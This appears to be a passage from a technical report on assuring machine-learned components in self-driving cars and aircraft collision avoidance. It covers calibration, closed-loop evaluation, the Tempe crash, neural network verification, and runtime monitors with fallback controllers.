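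To guarantee 95% over the whole run with the union bound, the engineer has to cut the error probability to 0.05% per step, which means 99.95% coverage. Under the ranking rule, the threshold is then the score at position (n + 1) × 0.9995, where n is the number of calibration images. That position exists only if n is at least 1,999. With fewer images, the prediction set has to include every possible answer, so a car that brakes whenever the set includes "pedestrian" would brake constantly. With exactly 1,999, the threshold is the highest score, so a single unusual image determines it.

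An hour of driving has 36,000 steps, so the same method needs at least 719,999 calibration images to keep the chance of an error in each hour at or below 5%. To lower that chance to one in a billion, it would need 36 trillion labelled images, or a billion hours of video.

She can do much better by treating each run as a single example. She takes the highest error score from each recorded run and applies the ranking rule to these scores. Then 19 runs are enough for a finite threshold with 95% coverage, and the guarantee applies to whole runs, as she wanted. But with only 19 runs, the threshold is the highest error score in any of them, so the sets may be very large. Future runs must also be exchangeable with the recorded ones, so she has to record runs again whenever her team changes the controller.

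Not every error leads to a collision, so these calculations overstate the danger. To justify a lower estimate, the engineer would have to show which errors are harmless.

### How driving changes the data

The cheapest way to test a driving network is offline. Engineers record an expert driver, give the network the same images and measure how much its outputs differ from the expert's actions. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey from 2026, explains that such a test scores the network in the situations the expert encountered. In a closed-loop test, the network drives, so it is scored in the situations its own actions create. If it steers slightly too far left, it will soon see the road from a position the expert never took. It has not been trained on that view, so its next error may be larger and take it further off course.

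Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018), in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, trained a varied set of networks to steer a simulated car through a town. They found that the networks' offline error was only weakly related to how well they drove, and that two networks with the same error could differ dramatically in their driving.

One reason is that an average error does not show the order in which errors occur. For example, two networks could each steer a car at 20 metres a second with an average error of one degree. The first points its car one degree to the left of the lane direction in one frame and one degree to the right in the next, so the car wobbles by 3.5 centimetres. The second always points its car one degree to the left, so the car drifts 35 centimetres every second and leaves its lane in about three seconds. Codevilla and colleagues found that errors on images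 from side-facing cameras predicted driving quality better than errors on forward-facing images, perhaps because a car that has begun to stray also sees the road at an angle.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts further evidence of the gap from 2023. Dauner and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between offline prediction error and closed-loop driving performance, and the method that came first offline in that year's nuPlan planning challenge drove poorly in the closed loop. Li and colleagues showed that a simple network could match the best offline scores on a popular dataset using only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road. This can work because recorded driving is mostly uneventful, so the best guess is usually that the car will carry on as before.

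Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison under harder conditions, with 82 variants of a driving network on 36 simulated routes. They measured closed-loop performance with the driving score, which multiplies the share of the route the car completes by a penalty for collisions and traffic violations. Two of the offline measures that Codevilla and colleagues proposed had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 with this score, where 1 is perfect. Aich and colleagues think these measures looked better in 2018 because the earlier tests used simple towns and ignored collisions.

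They also proposed their own measure, which gives errors more weight when the network is uncertain. To estimate uncertainty, they ran the network several times with random parts of it switched off and checked how much the answers varied. The measure had a correlation of 0.69 with driving scores, accounting for about half of their variation. In a small trial with a radio-controlled car on longer outdoor routes, however, a plain average error tracked the driving score better.

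Wang and colleagues compared published results for different driving systems. Across seven of them, the distance between the predicted path and the expert's path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score. A good offline measure of error should have a correlation close to −1, and with so few systems, −0.36 could easily be due to chance. The system with the smallest offline error had the second-lowest driving score.

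A newer offline score did much better. It checks whether the next four seconds of the planned path would cause a collision, leave the road or make too little progress, rather than comparing the path with an expert's. Its rank correlation with the driving score was 0.90 across eight systems. When Aich and colleagues tried the same score on their 82 variants, it predicted driving less well than their own measure did. Eight systems are too few to be conclusive, but the newer score seems to improve on path error for ranking very different designs.

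A ranking is not enough for a safety argument, though. An assessor needs to know how often the car will hit somebody, but the driving score mixes collisions with other things, such as unfinished routes. The collision part of the newer offline score correlated at only 0.45 with the driving score. SafeDrive, the system with the best collision result, came third on the full offline score and fifth in closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to penalties for driving too slowly, but the scoring rules they used for this comparison count speed separately, so the explanation is doubtful. All eight systems also had collision results between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, which makes them hard to tell apart.

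### Information lost between components: the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with an automated driving system developed by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip and first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact.

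The system worked in stages. Radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distances with laser light, detected objects. The system classified each one as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It used this label and the object's earlier positions to predict where the object would go. Finally, it planned the car's path and braked or steered if the two paths crossed. The table shows how the system handled the woman at each stage while the car travelled at about 45 miles an hour.

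| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path; not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
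| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; steering around her is no longer possible, and the system holds back braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The system plans to slow down gradually and sounds an alert |

Every time the classification changed, the system stopped using the woman's earlier positions to predict her path. From a single position, it could not calculate her speed or direction. It therefore treated her as stationary or, when the label was "vehicle" or "bicycle", sometimes predicted that she would follow the lane like other traffic. Yet the sensors had recorded her positions throughout, and a simple plot of them would have shown that she was crossing. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have covered about 6 metres, more than one and a half lanes, in the 4.4 seconds before the system detected the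 emergency.

Uncertainty was lost between components in the same way. The label "other" meant that the system had not identified the object, but the path prediction treated such objects as stationary. The design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, which was a gap in the requirements rather than between components.

The braking stage then added another second of delay. Uber's engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently and unnecessarily, so in an emergency the system held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. The system did not alert the operator when this second began. She had been looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, and looked up about one second before the impact.

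After the delay, the system would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could not, so the system planned a gradual slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. Braking at the system's maximum of 7 metres per second squared from the moment it recognised the emergency would have cut the impact speed to roughly 18 miles an hour. But the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach this maximum and had only 1.2 seconds.

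A delay that filters out false alarms can be reasonable if the system recognises hazards early or the operator is watching the road, but neither was true here. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed the problem, because "bicycle" is a nearly correct label for a woman pushing a bicycle.

The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking system, with separate evidence that it worked, but this system was switched off whenever Uber's was driving. The two systems used the same radar frequencies, and the brakes had no rule for prioritizing commands if both systems sent them. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed perfect sensors.

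The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. Better interfaces would not have fixed those problems, but they might have made the car less dependent on the operator's attention.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and removed the one-second delay. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* includes Uber's claim that the new version, when run on the sensor data from the crash, would have started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. That version also included other changes, so the claim does not show how much the interface repairs contributed.

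*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) gives more direct evidence that passing uncertainty to the controller helps. The researchers simulated a car that uses neural networks to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. They collected 45 scenarios in which giving the controller only single estimates from the networks led to a safety violation. They then trained another network to turn each estimate into a set of states that the car might be in, and had the controller respond to the riskiest. The car stayed safe in 33 of the scenarios and took only 2.8% longer on average to finish the corrected ones. The researchers suspect that in the other 12, the sets did not always contain the true state.

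Zheng and colleagues argue that an interface should pass on much more than a label. In their example, a detector that reports a pedestrian should also report its evidence, its uncertainty, where and for how long the report is valid, and the conditions in which the detector should be reliable. If it can't determine the answer, it should report that in a form the next component can act on.

### What a combined guarantee would need

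To combine several guarantees into one for the braking car, an engineer would first have to express them in compatible units. For the detector, a useful figure would be how many times per hour it misses a pedestrian in the car's path for more than a quarter of a second, the longest delay that would still let the car stop in the earlier braking calculation.

The guarantees also have to share their assumptions. If the detector's evidence covers daylight and the braking calculation covers dry roads, the combined argument covers only dry roads in daylight. The rest of the driving still counts towards the accident rate:

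P(collision) ≤ P(an assumption fails) + P(collision while all assumptions hold)

Even if the engineer proved that the last term is zero, the total might be as high as the probability that an assumption fails. Most of the techniques leave that probability out.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) try to estimate the overall chance of an unsafe run in a new environment. They build a model of the whole loop from recorded runs and give each unknown probability a range instead of a single value. A program then calculates the highest probability of an unsafe run that these ranges allow. Next, they collect data in the place where the system will work and calculate the probability that the new environment's values fall within the ranges. Suppose the model allows at most a 1% chance of an unsafe run and has a 90%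 chance of being valid in the new environment. In the worst case, the overall chance of an unsafe run is then almost 11%, nearly all of it from the 10% chance that the model is invalid. Wider ranges would make the model more likely to be valid but would raise the 1% limit on unsafe runs. Peper and colleagues tested the method only on two small simulated tasks, and a city street has far more unknown probabilities.

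Finally, the engineer needs to know how errors in different components depend on each other. Suppose a car's camera and radar each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects one. If the misses are independent, both sensors miss the same person once in a million cases. Now suppose all the misses happen in heavy rain, when the car meets 1% of its pedestrians and each sensor misses 1 in 10. Each sensor still misses 1 in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same person in 1 case out of 10,000, a hundred times more often, even if their misses in the rain are independent. If the same people are hard for both sensors to detect, the figure could be as high as 1 in 1,000. The suppliers of the camera and the radar cannot distinguish these cases by testing their sensors separately, so the manufacturer has to test both together on the same pedestrians. The same problem arises when a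 learned component and its monitor rely on the same camera.

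## The view that the learned controller must be verified

A guarantee that holds on average still allows the system to fail on some inputs, and engineers usually can't tell which ones. A formal proof rules out failure on every input it covers, as long as the mathematical model behind it is right. People who hold this view want such a proof for the learned controller together with the physical system it controls, at least where a failure could kill someone.

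Their main argument is that even a small controller has more possible inputs than anyone can test, and that a deadly failure may occur on very few of them. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, measured how easily tests can miss such failures. They simulated encounters between two aircraft, one of which followed turn advice from neural networks. When the aircraft were also converging in altitude, about one random encounter in 21 million ended in a near collision. An earlier evaluation of the same networks used 1.5 million simulations. A test with that many random encounters of this kind would have had a 93% chance of finding no failures.

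These encounters covered all speeds and angles evenly, so the figures don't measure how often aircraft would nearly collide in real traffic. But they do show that a large test campaign can still miss a fault that a proof would have to rule out. A failed proof can also be useful, because it often produces a specific input that engineers can replay and study.

### How a network is verified

In many networks, each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results to get a number z. If z is negative, the neuron replaces it with zero. Engineers call this second operation a ReLU and write it as max(0, z).

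One way to verify a network is to search for an input that violates the property. The verification program writes the network as a list of numerical constraints, then adds constraints that keep the input within the allowed range and require the property to be false. If no set of numbers satisfies all the constraints, the property is proved for every allowed input. If some set does, it contains a counterexample.

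The weighted sums are easy to handle because they are linear equations. The ReLUs are hard because each has two cases, passing z through unchanged or outputting zero. A network with 300 neurons has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, a number with 91 digits.

*Reluplex* (2017), by Guy Katz and colleagues, introduced a way to avoid most of these combinations. The program first solves the linear equations and lets some neurons have outputs that don't match their inputs. It then repairs the mismatches one at a time, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repairs are not enough. It could verify networks about ten times larger than earlier tools could.

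Another approach is to carry bounds through the network layer by layer. For example, a tiny network might calculate max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for an input x between −1 and 1, with a requirement that the output never exceed 1.5. Each of the two neurons outputs a value between 0 and 1, so simple bounds allow a total of up to 2, and the proof fails. But the true maximum is 1, because the two neurons are never active together.

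The program can fix this by splitting the input range at zero, a method called branch and bound. In each half, one neuron is always off, so the total is at most 1, which proves the property. The program can also avoid the split by using a better bound for each neuron, a straight line in x instead of a fixed range. The first neuron is never above (1 + x)/2 and the second is never above (1 − x)/2, so their sum is at most 1 for every x. Estornell and colleagues use linear bounds like these, which programs can calculate for equations of motion as well as for networks.

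### From one decision to the whole loop

These methods prove something about one run of a network, from one input to one output. To prove that a car or an aircraft stays safe, an engineer also has to include the physics, because each action changes the next input. Reachability analysis starts with the set of all states the system might be in, finds every action the network might output in those states, and uses the equations of motion to work out every state that could follow. It then repeats the calculation from this new set. If none of the sets contains a collision, the modelled system cannot collide within the number of steps calculated.

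Suppose a pedestrian is 30 to 31 metres ahead of the car, which is travelling at 19 to 20 metres a second. A tenth of a second later, she is between 28.0 and 29.1 metres ahead. If the network brakes firmly in every starting state within these ranges, the car's speed is now between 18.2 and 19.2 metres a second. If the program cannot prove that the network does so in all of them, it has to allow for speeds from 18.2 to 20 metres a second.

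The exact sets are usually too complicated to calculate, so programs use simpler sets that contain them. A safety proof based on these larger sets is still valid, but the extra states multiply from step to step. After enough steps, the set may include collisions that could never happen, and the program then fails to prove safety even though the system is safe.

A barrier function lets engineers prove safety without stepping through time. It gives every state a number that is zero or more at all starting states and negative at all unsafe ones. If engineers can prove that the system never moves from a state with a non-negative number to one with a negative number, it stays safe indefinitely. Researchers often train a neural network to act as the barrier function, then verify it over all possible states. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*,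 point out that the work of verification grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For example, a grid with 100 values per variable has 10,000 points for two variables and a trillion for six. They propose checking only the states the system could soon reach while it is running, which turns the proof into a kind of runtime monitor.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS X is a family of systems that tell pilots or unmanned aircraft how to avoid a mid-air collision. The version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, can advise turns. Its designers wrote a probabilistic model of encounters and calculated a score for each possible advisory in each situation, rather than training the system on examples. The system looks up the current situation in the resulting table and issues the advisory with the best score.

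The table is too big for the computers on aircraft. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, the full calculation produces hundreds of gigabytes. The table for horizontal advice still exceeds 2 gigabytes after its designers shrank it by a factor of about 180, while recent versions of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate the table. Together, the networks are about 1,000 times smaller than the table.

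Each network has 300 neurons and covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are at the same height. Its inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, the two angles that describe the encounter, and both speeds. It scores five advisories: a weak left turn, a strong left turn, a weak right turn, a strong right turn, and no action.

Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to check ten properties of these networks. One was that the network advises a turn if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Some checks took seconds and others days, and a few did not finish. But each completed proof covered every combination of distance, angle and speed in the stated range, which no set of test flights could do.

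#### The search backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran asked whether an aircraft that follows these networks avoids collisions. They assumed ideal conditions: perfect sensors, an aircraft that obeyed each advisory immediately, and another aircraft that flew straight at a constant speed.

They started from near collisions, which they defined as states where the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart horizontally. They divided these into 1,267,200 small regions by position, speed, heading, previous advisory and whether the height gap had been closing. For each region, their program calculated where the aircraft must have been a second earlier. It ran the networks on those earlier states, kept the ones where the networks would have issued the advisory that led to the near collision, and went back another second. If no earlier states remained, no flight could end in that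 region. If the program reached a state where the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it had found a complete path from a normal start to a near collision.

To keep the number of states finite, Bak and Tran rounded positions, speeds and headings to a grid before passing them to the networks. A near collision in this rounded system might not occur in the original, so they checked each path they found by replaying it without rounding. The search usually took less than a minute to find a path on which the original networks also failed.

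In one case, the system's own aircraft was flying slowly and turned as soon as the other came into range, but it could not get out of the way in time. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might fix this. In a more worrying case, a faster aircraft was approaching from behind, and the system's own aircraft was already moving out of its path when the networks turned it back. In a third case, the advisory switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. The angle to the other aircraft had just passed from −180 to 180 degrees, so a tiny change in the actual direction produced a huge jump in the network's input.

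Bak and Tran could prove safety only under narrower conditions. They showed that the rounded system had no near collisions when its own aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, faster than an airliner normally cruises. The proof took about 32 minutes and does not extend to the original networks. They found a failure in the original system too, at 964 feet per second, just below that range.

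Random simulation alone might have led an engineer to conclude wrongly that only slow aircraft were at risk of these failures. In 150 million simulated encounters at equal height, the system's own aircraft never flew faster than 452 feet per second in a failure, but the backward search found a failure at equal height at 882 feet per second.

#### Why both results can be true

Reluplex's proofs are consistent with the near collisions that Bak and Tran found. The property about an aircraft directly ahead requires only that the network advise some turn in a single decision. It doesn't require the turn to come early enough, or the next advisory a second later to continue it. An aircraft could get a turn advisory every time the property requires one and still hit the other aircraft. To rule out a collision, the property must specify the distance between the aircraft throughout the encounter, and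 the proof must include their motion.

The result is a strong argument against relying on proofs about the network alone, but it supports closed-loop verification, which found the failures quickly. It concerns an early prototype, so it is not evidence that the ACAS Xu system in today's standards is unsafe. Bak and Tran also did not analyse the original table, so their work does not show whether it would have failed in the same encounters.

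### Safety Nets

If engineers trust the table, they can try to prove that the networks always give the same advice. The German Aerospace Center's August 2026 study of Safety Nets does this for two simplified open-source systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. The researchers trained networks on the whole table, ran them on every entry and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. In service, the system first looks for a stored correction for the current situation and uses the network only if there is none. The combination therefore agrees with the table at every entry, however poor the network is, but a poor network needs more corrections.

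| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries checked | 2.15 million | 36.5 million |
| Entries the networks reproduce | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total size | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |
| Reduction from a 4 GiB table | About 860 times | About 18 times |

Both systems would fit in the memory of current aircraft computers, and on a workstation they took less than a ten-thousandth of a second to produce an output. ACAS X has to produce one about once a second.

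The reductions look better than they are because they are measured against 4 GiB, the memory needed for a much fuller version of ACAS X. The simplified horizontal system fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, which removes two of the variables that make the real table so large. A plain list of the best advisory at every grid point, at one byte each, would take about 2 MiB for the horizontal system and 35 MiB for the vertical one. Both are smaller than the Safety Nets. The researchers estimate that more compact storage would reduce the vertical system to about 20 MiB, and they warn against using their sizes to predict those of a production system. For the full range of conditions, each part of the horizontal table would have over a billion entries instead of about 54,000. It is still unknown whether networks would save much space at that scale.

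The guarantee also applies only at the grid points. The horizontal grid has 41 values for each angle, spaced about 9 degrees apart. The system rounds the real situation to the nearest point, so it may treat an aircraft 20,000 feet away as being some 1,600 feet to one side of its real position. The original table instead blends the scores of neighbouring entries. A Safety Net (2021) proved agreement over continuous regions between grid points, but only for one pair of speeds and for aircraft already at the same height.

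Even perfect agreement with the table shows only that the system is as safe as the table. Engineers would still have to analyse the closed loop to find out whether the aircraft avoid each other. Bak and Tran's backward search should suit this task, since it was designed for systems that round their inputs and needs only to run the controller, without inspecting its internals.

### What the tools can handle in 2026

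Developers compare verification tools in a yearly competition that gives each tool a set of networks, properties and time limits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. Three of them solved all 186 problems based on the ACAS Xu networks within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. They proved the property in 139 cases and found a counterexample in the other 47. Properties of these networks' single decisions are now easy to check.

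Image classifiers are harder to verify. One set of 200 problems uses networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters and colour pictures of only 32 by 32 pixels. The best tool solved 80% of these problems within 100 seconds each. Its developers had proposed the problems and left out the easiest cases, so the tool would do better on an ordinary selection. On a harder set of 60 problems, it solved 63.3%.

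The networks in the harder set were trained to make proofs easier, and their accuracy was modest. One classified 57% of small test pictures correctly. For 35% of the pictures, the best tool could prove that the network's answer was correct and would stay the same if every colour value changed by up to 8 steps out of 255. Both figures would be far too low for a pedestrian detector.

The competition also includes a network with 138 million parameters, but some of the 18 problems for that network allow changes to only a single pixel. The competition's object detector, a version of the YOLO design used in SMIRK, has a much smaller core than the original and processes images of 52 by 52 pixels. A 640-by-480 camera image has more than 100 times as many pixels.

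An assessor would also need to trust the tools. Ladner and colleagues counted 94 results from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, though the winner had only one. Many tools assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a network can behave slightly differently from the one in the proof. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. This would also help with tools whose code few people have studied, such as the second-placed tool, which its developers wrote largely with an AI coding assistant.

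### Cameras

The main objection to this view is that collision avoidance is an unusually easy case. The ACAS Xu networks receive five numbers with clear physical meanings, and a table defines the right answer. A car's detector receives hundreds of thousands of pixels, and nobody has formally defined which images contain a pedestrian. Critics conclude that engineers can verify only the parts of the system they were least worried about.

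One reply is that the requirement can describe positions instead of images. Engineers can write "the car never reaches the pedestrian" precisely, but proving it then requires a model of how the camera image depends on those positions. Estornell and colleagues have such a model for simple drawings, and they tested their method on three standard control exercises: a cart balancing a pole, a pendulum and a two-link arm.

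For realistic scenes, some researchers train another network to generate the images. In one competition problem, a network generates images of a taxiway given the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading, and two numbers representing changes in the surroundings. Joining it to the image-based controller forms a single network with four inputs, which is small enough to verify. But the proof covers only images that the image-generating network can produce, and Estornell and colleagues warn that it may miss some that a real camera would take.

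Another competition problem uses detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms instead of invented images. The tools must prove that a classifier gives the same output when the camera moves slightly. In Ladner and colleagues' example, the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a camera shakes on a moving car.

Some verification researchers accept a weaker guarantee for large networks. The verification tool NNV, for example, includes a method based on conformal prediction, which scales better than exact proof but gives only a probability that the property holds.

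Engineers can also verify the controller separately from the camera by assuming a limit on the error in the position it receives and proving that the loop is safe for every error within that limit. Bak and Tran describe an earlier closed-loop analysis of a simplified collision avoidance system that could account for sensor errors and pilot delay in this way. For the braking car, engineers might assume that the detector reports every pedestrian within a quarter of a second and locates her to within half a metre. This is probably the most practical reply, but it doesn't prove that the detector stays within those limits on real roads. Engineers would need other evidence for that, and they disagree about whether anyone can state such limits precisely enough for perception.

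## The view that a trusted part should limit the learned part

Engineers may not need a proof about the learned component if it can never make the system unsafe. In runtime assurance, they surround it with a monitor and a conventional fallback controller. If these parts can keep the system safe whatever the learned component does, only they need the highest assurance. The usual assurance methods work for them because they are conventional software. In its slides *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), the avionics company Collins Aerospace accepts that the learned component may still behave unexpectedly, as long as the architecture keeps that behavior from affecting safety.

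### From Simplex to an aircraft standard

The idea is older than the current interest in neural networks. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace it to the Simplex architecture, which Seto, Sha and colleagues proposed in 1998. Simplex has a high-performance controller that nobody fully trusts, a simpler safe controller, and a monitor that decides which one runs the system. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), its original purpose was to let engineers test complex new controllers on critical systems and replace control software while a system was running.

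*Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar arrangement in the Boeing 777. A second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, runs alongside the complex main controller and keeps the aircraft within the limits of the earlier design.

The standards organisation ASTM has made the approach an aircraft standard, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2017), covered only the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers aircraft systems more broadly, though it was still written with unmanned aircraft in mind. It applies to any function without conventional aviation assurance, including a neural network or a part bought from a car supplier.

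Designers who follow the standard set two limits. If the system crosses the outer limit, the architecture has failed. The monitor switches to a fallback when the system reaches the inner limit. The gap between the limits has to leave enough time for the whole recovery, so ASTM requires designers to quantify every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery manoeuvre.

The standard's main example is a system on US Air Force F-16s that prevents crashes into the ground. Here the untrusted component is the pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious. When impact is imminent, an autopilot takes over and flies a recovery manoeuvre. It returns control to the pilot once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

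Nagarajan and colleagues explain that in runtime assurance, the monitor, switch and fallback need the same assurance level that the untrusted function would otherwise have needed. This is level A if a failure of that function would be catastrophic. Runtime assurance saves effort because developers apply level A to less code and can retrain the network after certification without repeating most of the work.

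### When to switch

The monitor has to switch to the fallback while the fallback can still recover. Waiting until the system reaches the outer limit will usually be too late; a car travelling at 20 metres a second, for example, cannot stop instantly. At each step, the learned controller proposes an action, and the monitor predicts the resulting state and checks whether the fallback could keep the system safe starting from there. If it could, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the fallback takes over immediately from the current state, which passed the same check one step earlier.

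Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 metres a second. The fallback is full braking at 8 metres per second squared, which stops the car in 25 metres. The monitor checks ten times a second. A pedestrian is standing 30 metres ahead, and the learned controller keeps issuing commands to drive on.

| Distance now | Predicted distance at the next check | Needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
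| 30 m | 28 m | 25 m | The car drives on |
| 28 m | 26 m | 25 m | The car drives on |
| 26 m | 24 m | 25 m | The fallback brakes, and the car stops 1 m short |

The monitor only needs the set of states from which the fallback can recover, so it can work without information about how the learned controller works. For the car, a short formula describes this set, but other systems may need the reachability analysis used in closed-loop verification. Engineers can run that analysis in advance because the fallback is simple. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) did this for a wheeled robot. The analysis took about 100 minutes per fallback on a laptop, after which each decision on the robot took 0.03 milliseconds on average and 4.1 milliseconds at most.

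### Barrier functions and predictive filters

With a switch, the car drives on normally until the last moment and then brakes as hard as it can. A control barrier function restricts the learned controller more gradually. As in proofs with barrier functions, engineers choose a function h(x) that is zero or positive when the state x is safe. They then allow an action u only if

ḣ(x,u) ≥ −α(h(x))

Here ḣ is the rate at which h changes under that action, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. h may fall quickly when it is large, far from danger, but only slowly near the boundary and not at all at h = 0. A system that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

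For the braking car, the state consists of the distance d to a standing pedestrian and the speed v. The action u is the deceleration, which can be anything from 0 to the maximum, a. The distance alone would be a poor choice for h, because it falls at the rate v however hard the car brakes at that moment. A better choice is the distance left over after full braking:

h = d − v²/(2a)

As the car moves, d falls at the rate v. Braking reduces the speed at the rate u, which reduces v²/(2a) at the rate vu/a. So ḣ = −v + vu/a. If α(h) is a constant γ times h, the condition becomes

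u ≥ a(1 − γh/v)

At 20 metres a second and 30 metres from the pedestrian, h is 5 metres. The car has to brake at 6 metres per second squared or more if γ = 1 per second, but doesn't have to brake yet if γ = 4. At this speed, the filter starts to require braking at 45 metres for γ = 1 and at 30 metres for γ = 4. A larger γ therefore gives the learned controller more freedom but leads to harder braking later. When h reaches zero, the car must brake fully whatever γ is. If the learned controller already brakes hard enough, the filter doesn't change its action. Otherwise, the filter raises the deceleration to the required minimum.

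Full braking satisfies this condition whenever h is not negative, so the filter always has an allowed action. More complicated systems have no such simple fallback. Jäger and colleagues describe constructing a valid barrier function for nonlinear systems with limited inputs as an open problem. Several constraints can also conflict and leave no allowed action, and near the boundary a filter may turn on and off so rapidly that it wears out the machinery.

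A predictive safety filter instead predicts the system's motion several steps ahead. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, note that such filters rely on model predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly works out a short plan and carries out only its first step. The filter searches for a plan that ends somewhere safe and whose first action is as close as possible to the learned controller's. For the car, the plan might be to drive on for a tenth of a second and then brake to a stop. If the filter finds no plan at the next step, the car can carry out the rest of the old one. The search must finish within a fraction of a second, which is hard to guarantee when the equations of motion are complicated.

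All these methods depend on an accurate model of the car. If the car can brake at only 5 metres per second squared on a wet road, it needs 40 metres to stop. A monitor set to 8 would start braking only 25 metres from the pedestrian, and the car would hit the pedestrian at about 27 miles an hour. Engineers can use 5 in the formula all year, but then the car will brake earlier than necessary on dry days.

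### A robot that left its path

Jäger and colleagues measured how much an imperfect model matters. Their robot, built for deliveries in towns, had to stay within 1 metre of a planned path. They deliberately made its main controller fail, and the monitor had to switch to a fallback before the robot exceeded that limit. The monitor predicted between 0.05 seconds (one control step) and 0.75 seconds ahead. The table shows the largest deviations from the path.

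| Prediction | Simulation with the model from the proof | Simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, gentle curve | Real robot, three curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.98 m | 3.28 m | 11.44 m |
| 0.25 s | Not tested | 1.22 m | 2.31 m |
| 0.5 s | Not tested | 0.81 m | 1.11 m |
| 0.75 s | Not tested | 0.47 m | 0.68 m |

In theory, predicting one step ahead is enough, and it was enough in the matching simulation. On the real robot, the same rule allowed a deviation of more than 11 metres because the model left out effects such as wheel slip and motor delays. With predictions half a second ahead, the robot exceeded the limit in 3 of 129 interventions.

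With a prediction time of 0.75 seconds, there were no violations in 70 interventions. If the interventions were independent, a true violation rate of 4% would still produce that result about 5% of the time. The team chose the prediction time by trial, so their evidence for the real robot is a test result rather than a proof. They suggest adding wheel slip and motor delays to the model before calculating the recoverable states.

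They then let a neural network, trained to imitate a person steering the robot by hand, drive the robot along an urban test track. The team used a prediction horizon of 0.6 seconds, which they had not tried on the robot with deliberate faults. In three runs, the fallbacks took over about once per run, for at most 1.05 seconds, and the largest deviation was 0.41 metres. These figures leave out interventions at the start and end of the route, which the team blames on breaks in the planned path.

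The results suggest that a monitor can protect a reasonably good learned controller without interrupting it much. However, the team did not compare these runs with unmonitored ones, so the results don't show whether the network would have broken the limit without the monitor or how much time the interventions added.

### When the monitor has the wrong information

The braking formula works only if d is correct. If the detector misses the pedestrian, the monitor calculates that the road is clear and lets the car drive on. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is the main weakness of Simplex for cars, where perception is more complicated and error-prone than control. The usual design duplicates the controller but not the perception, so the car's safety still depends on a large neural network that nobody has verified.

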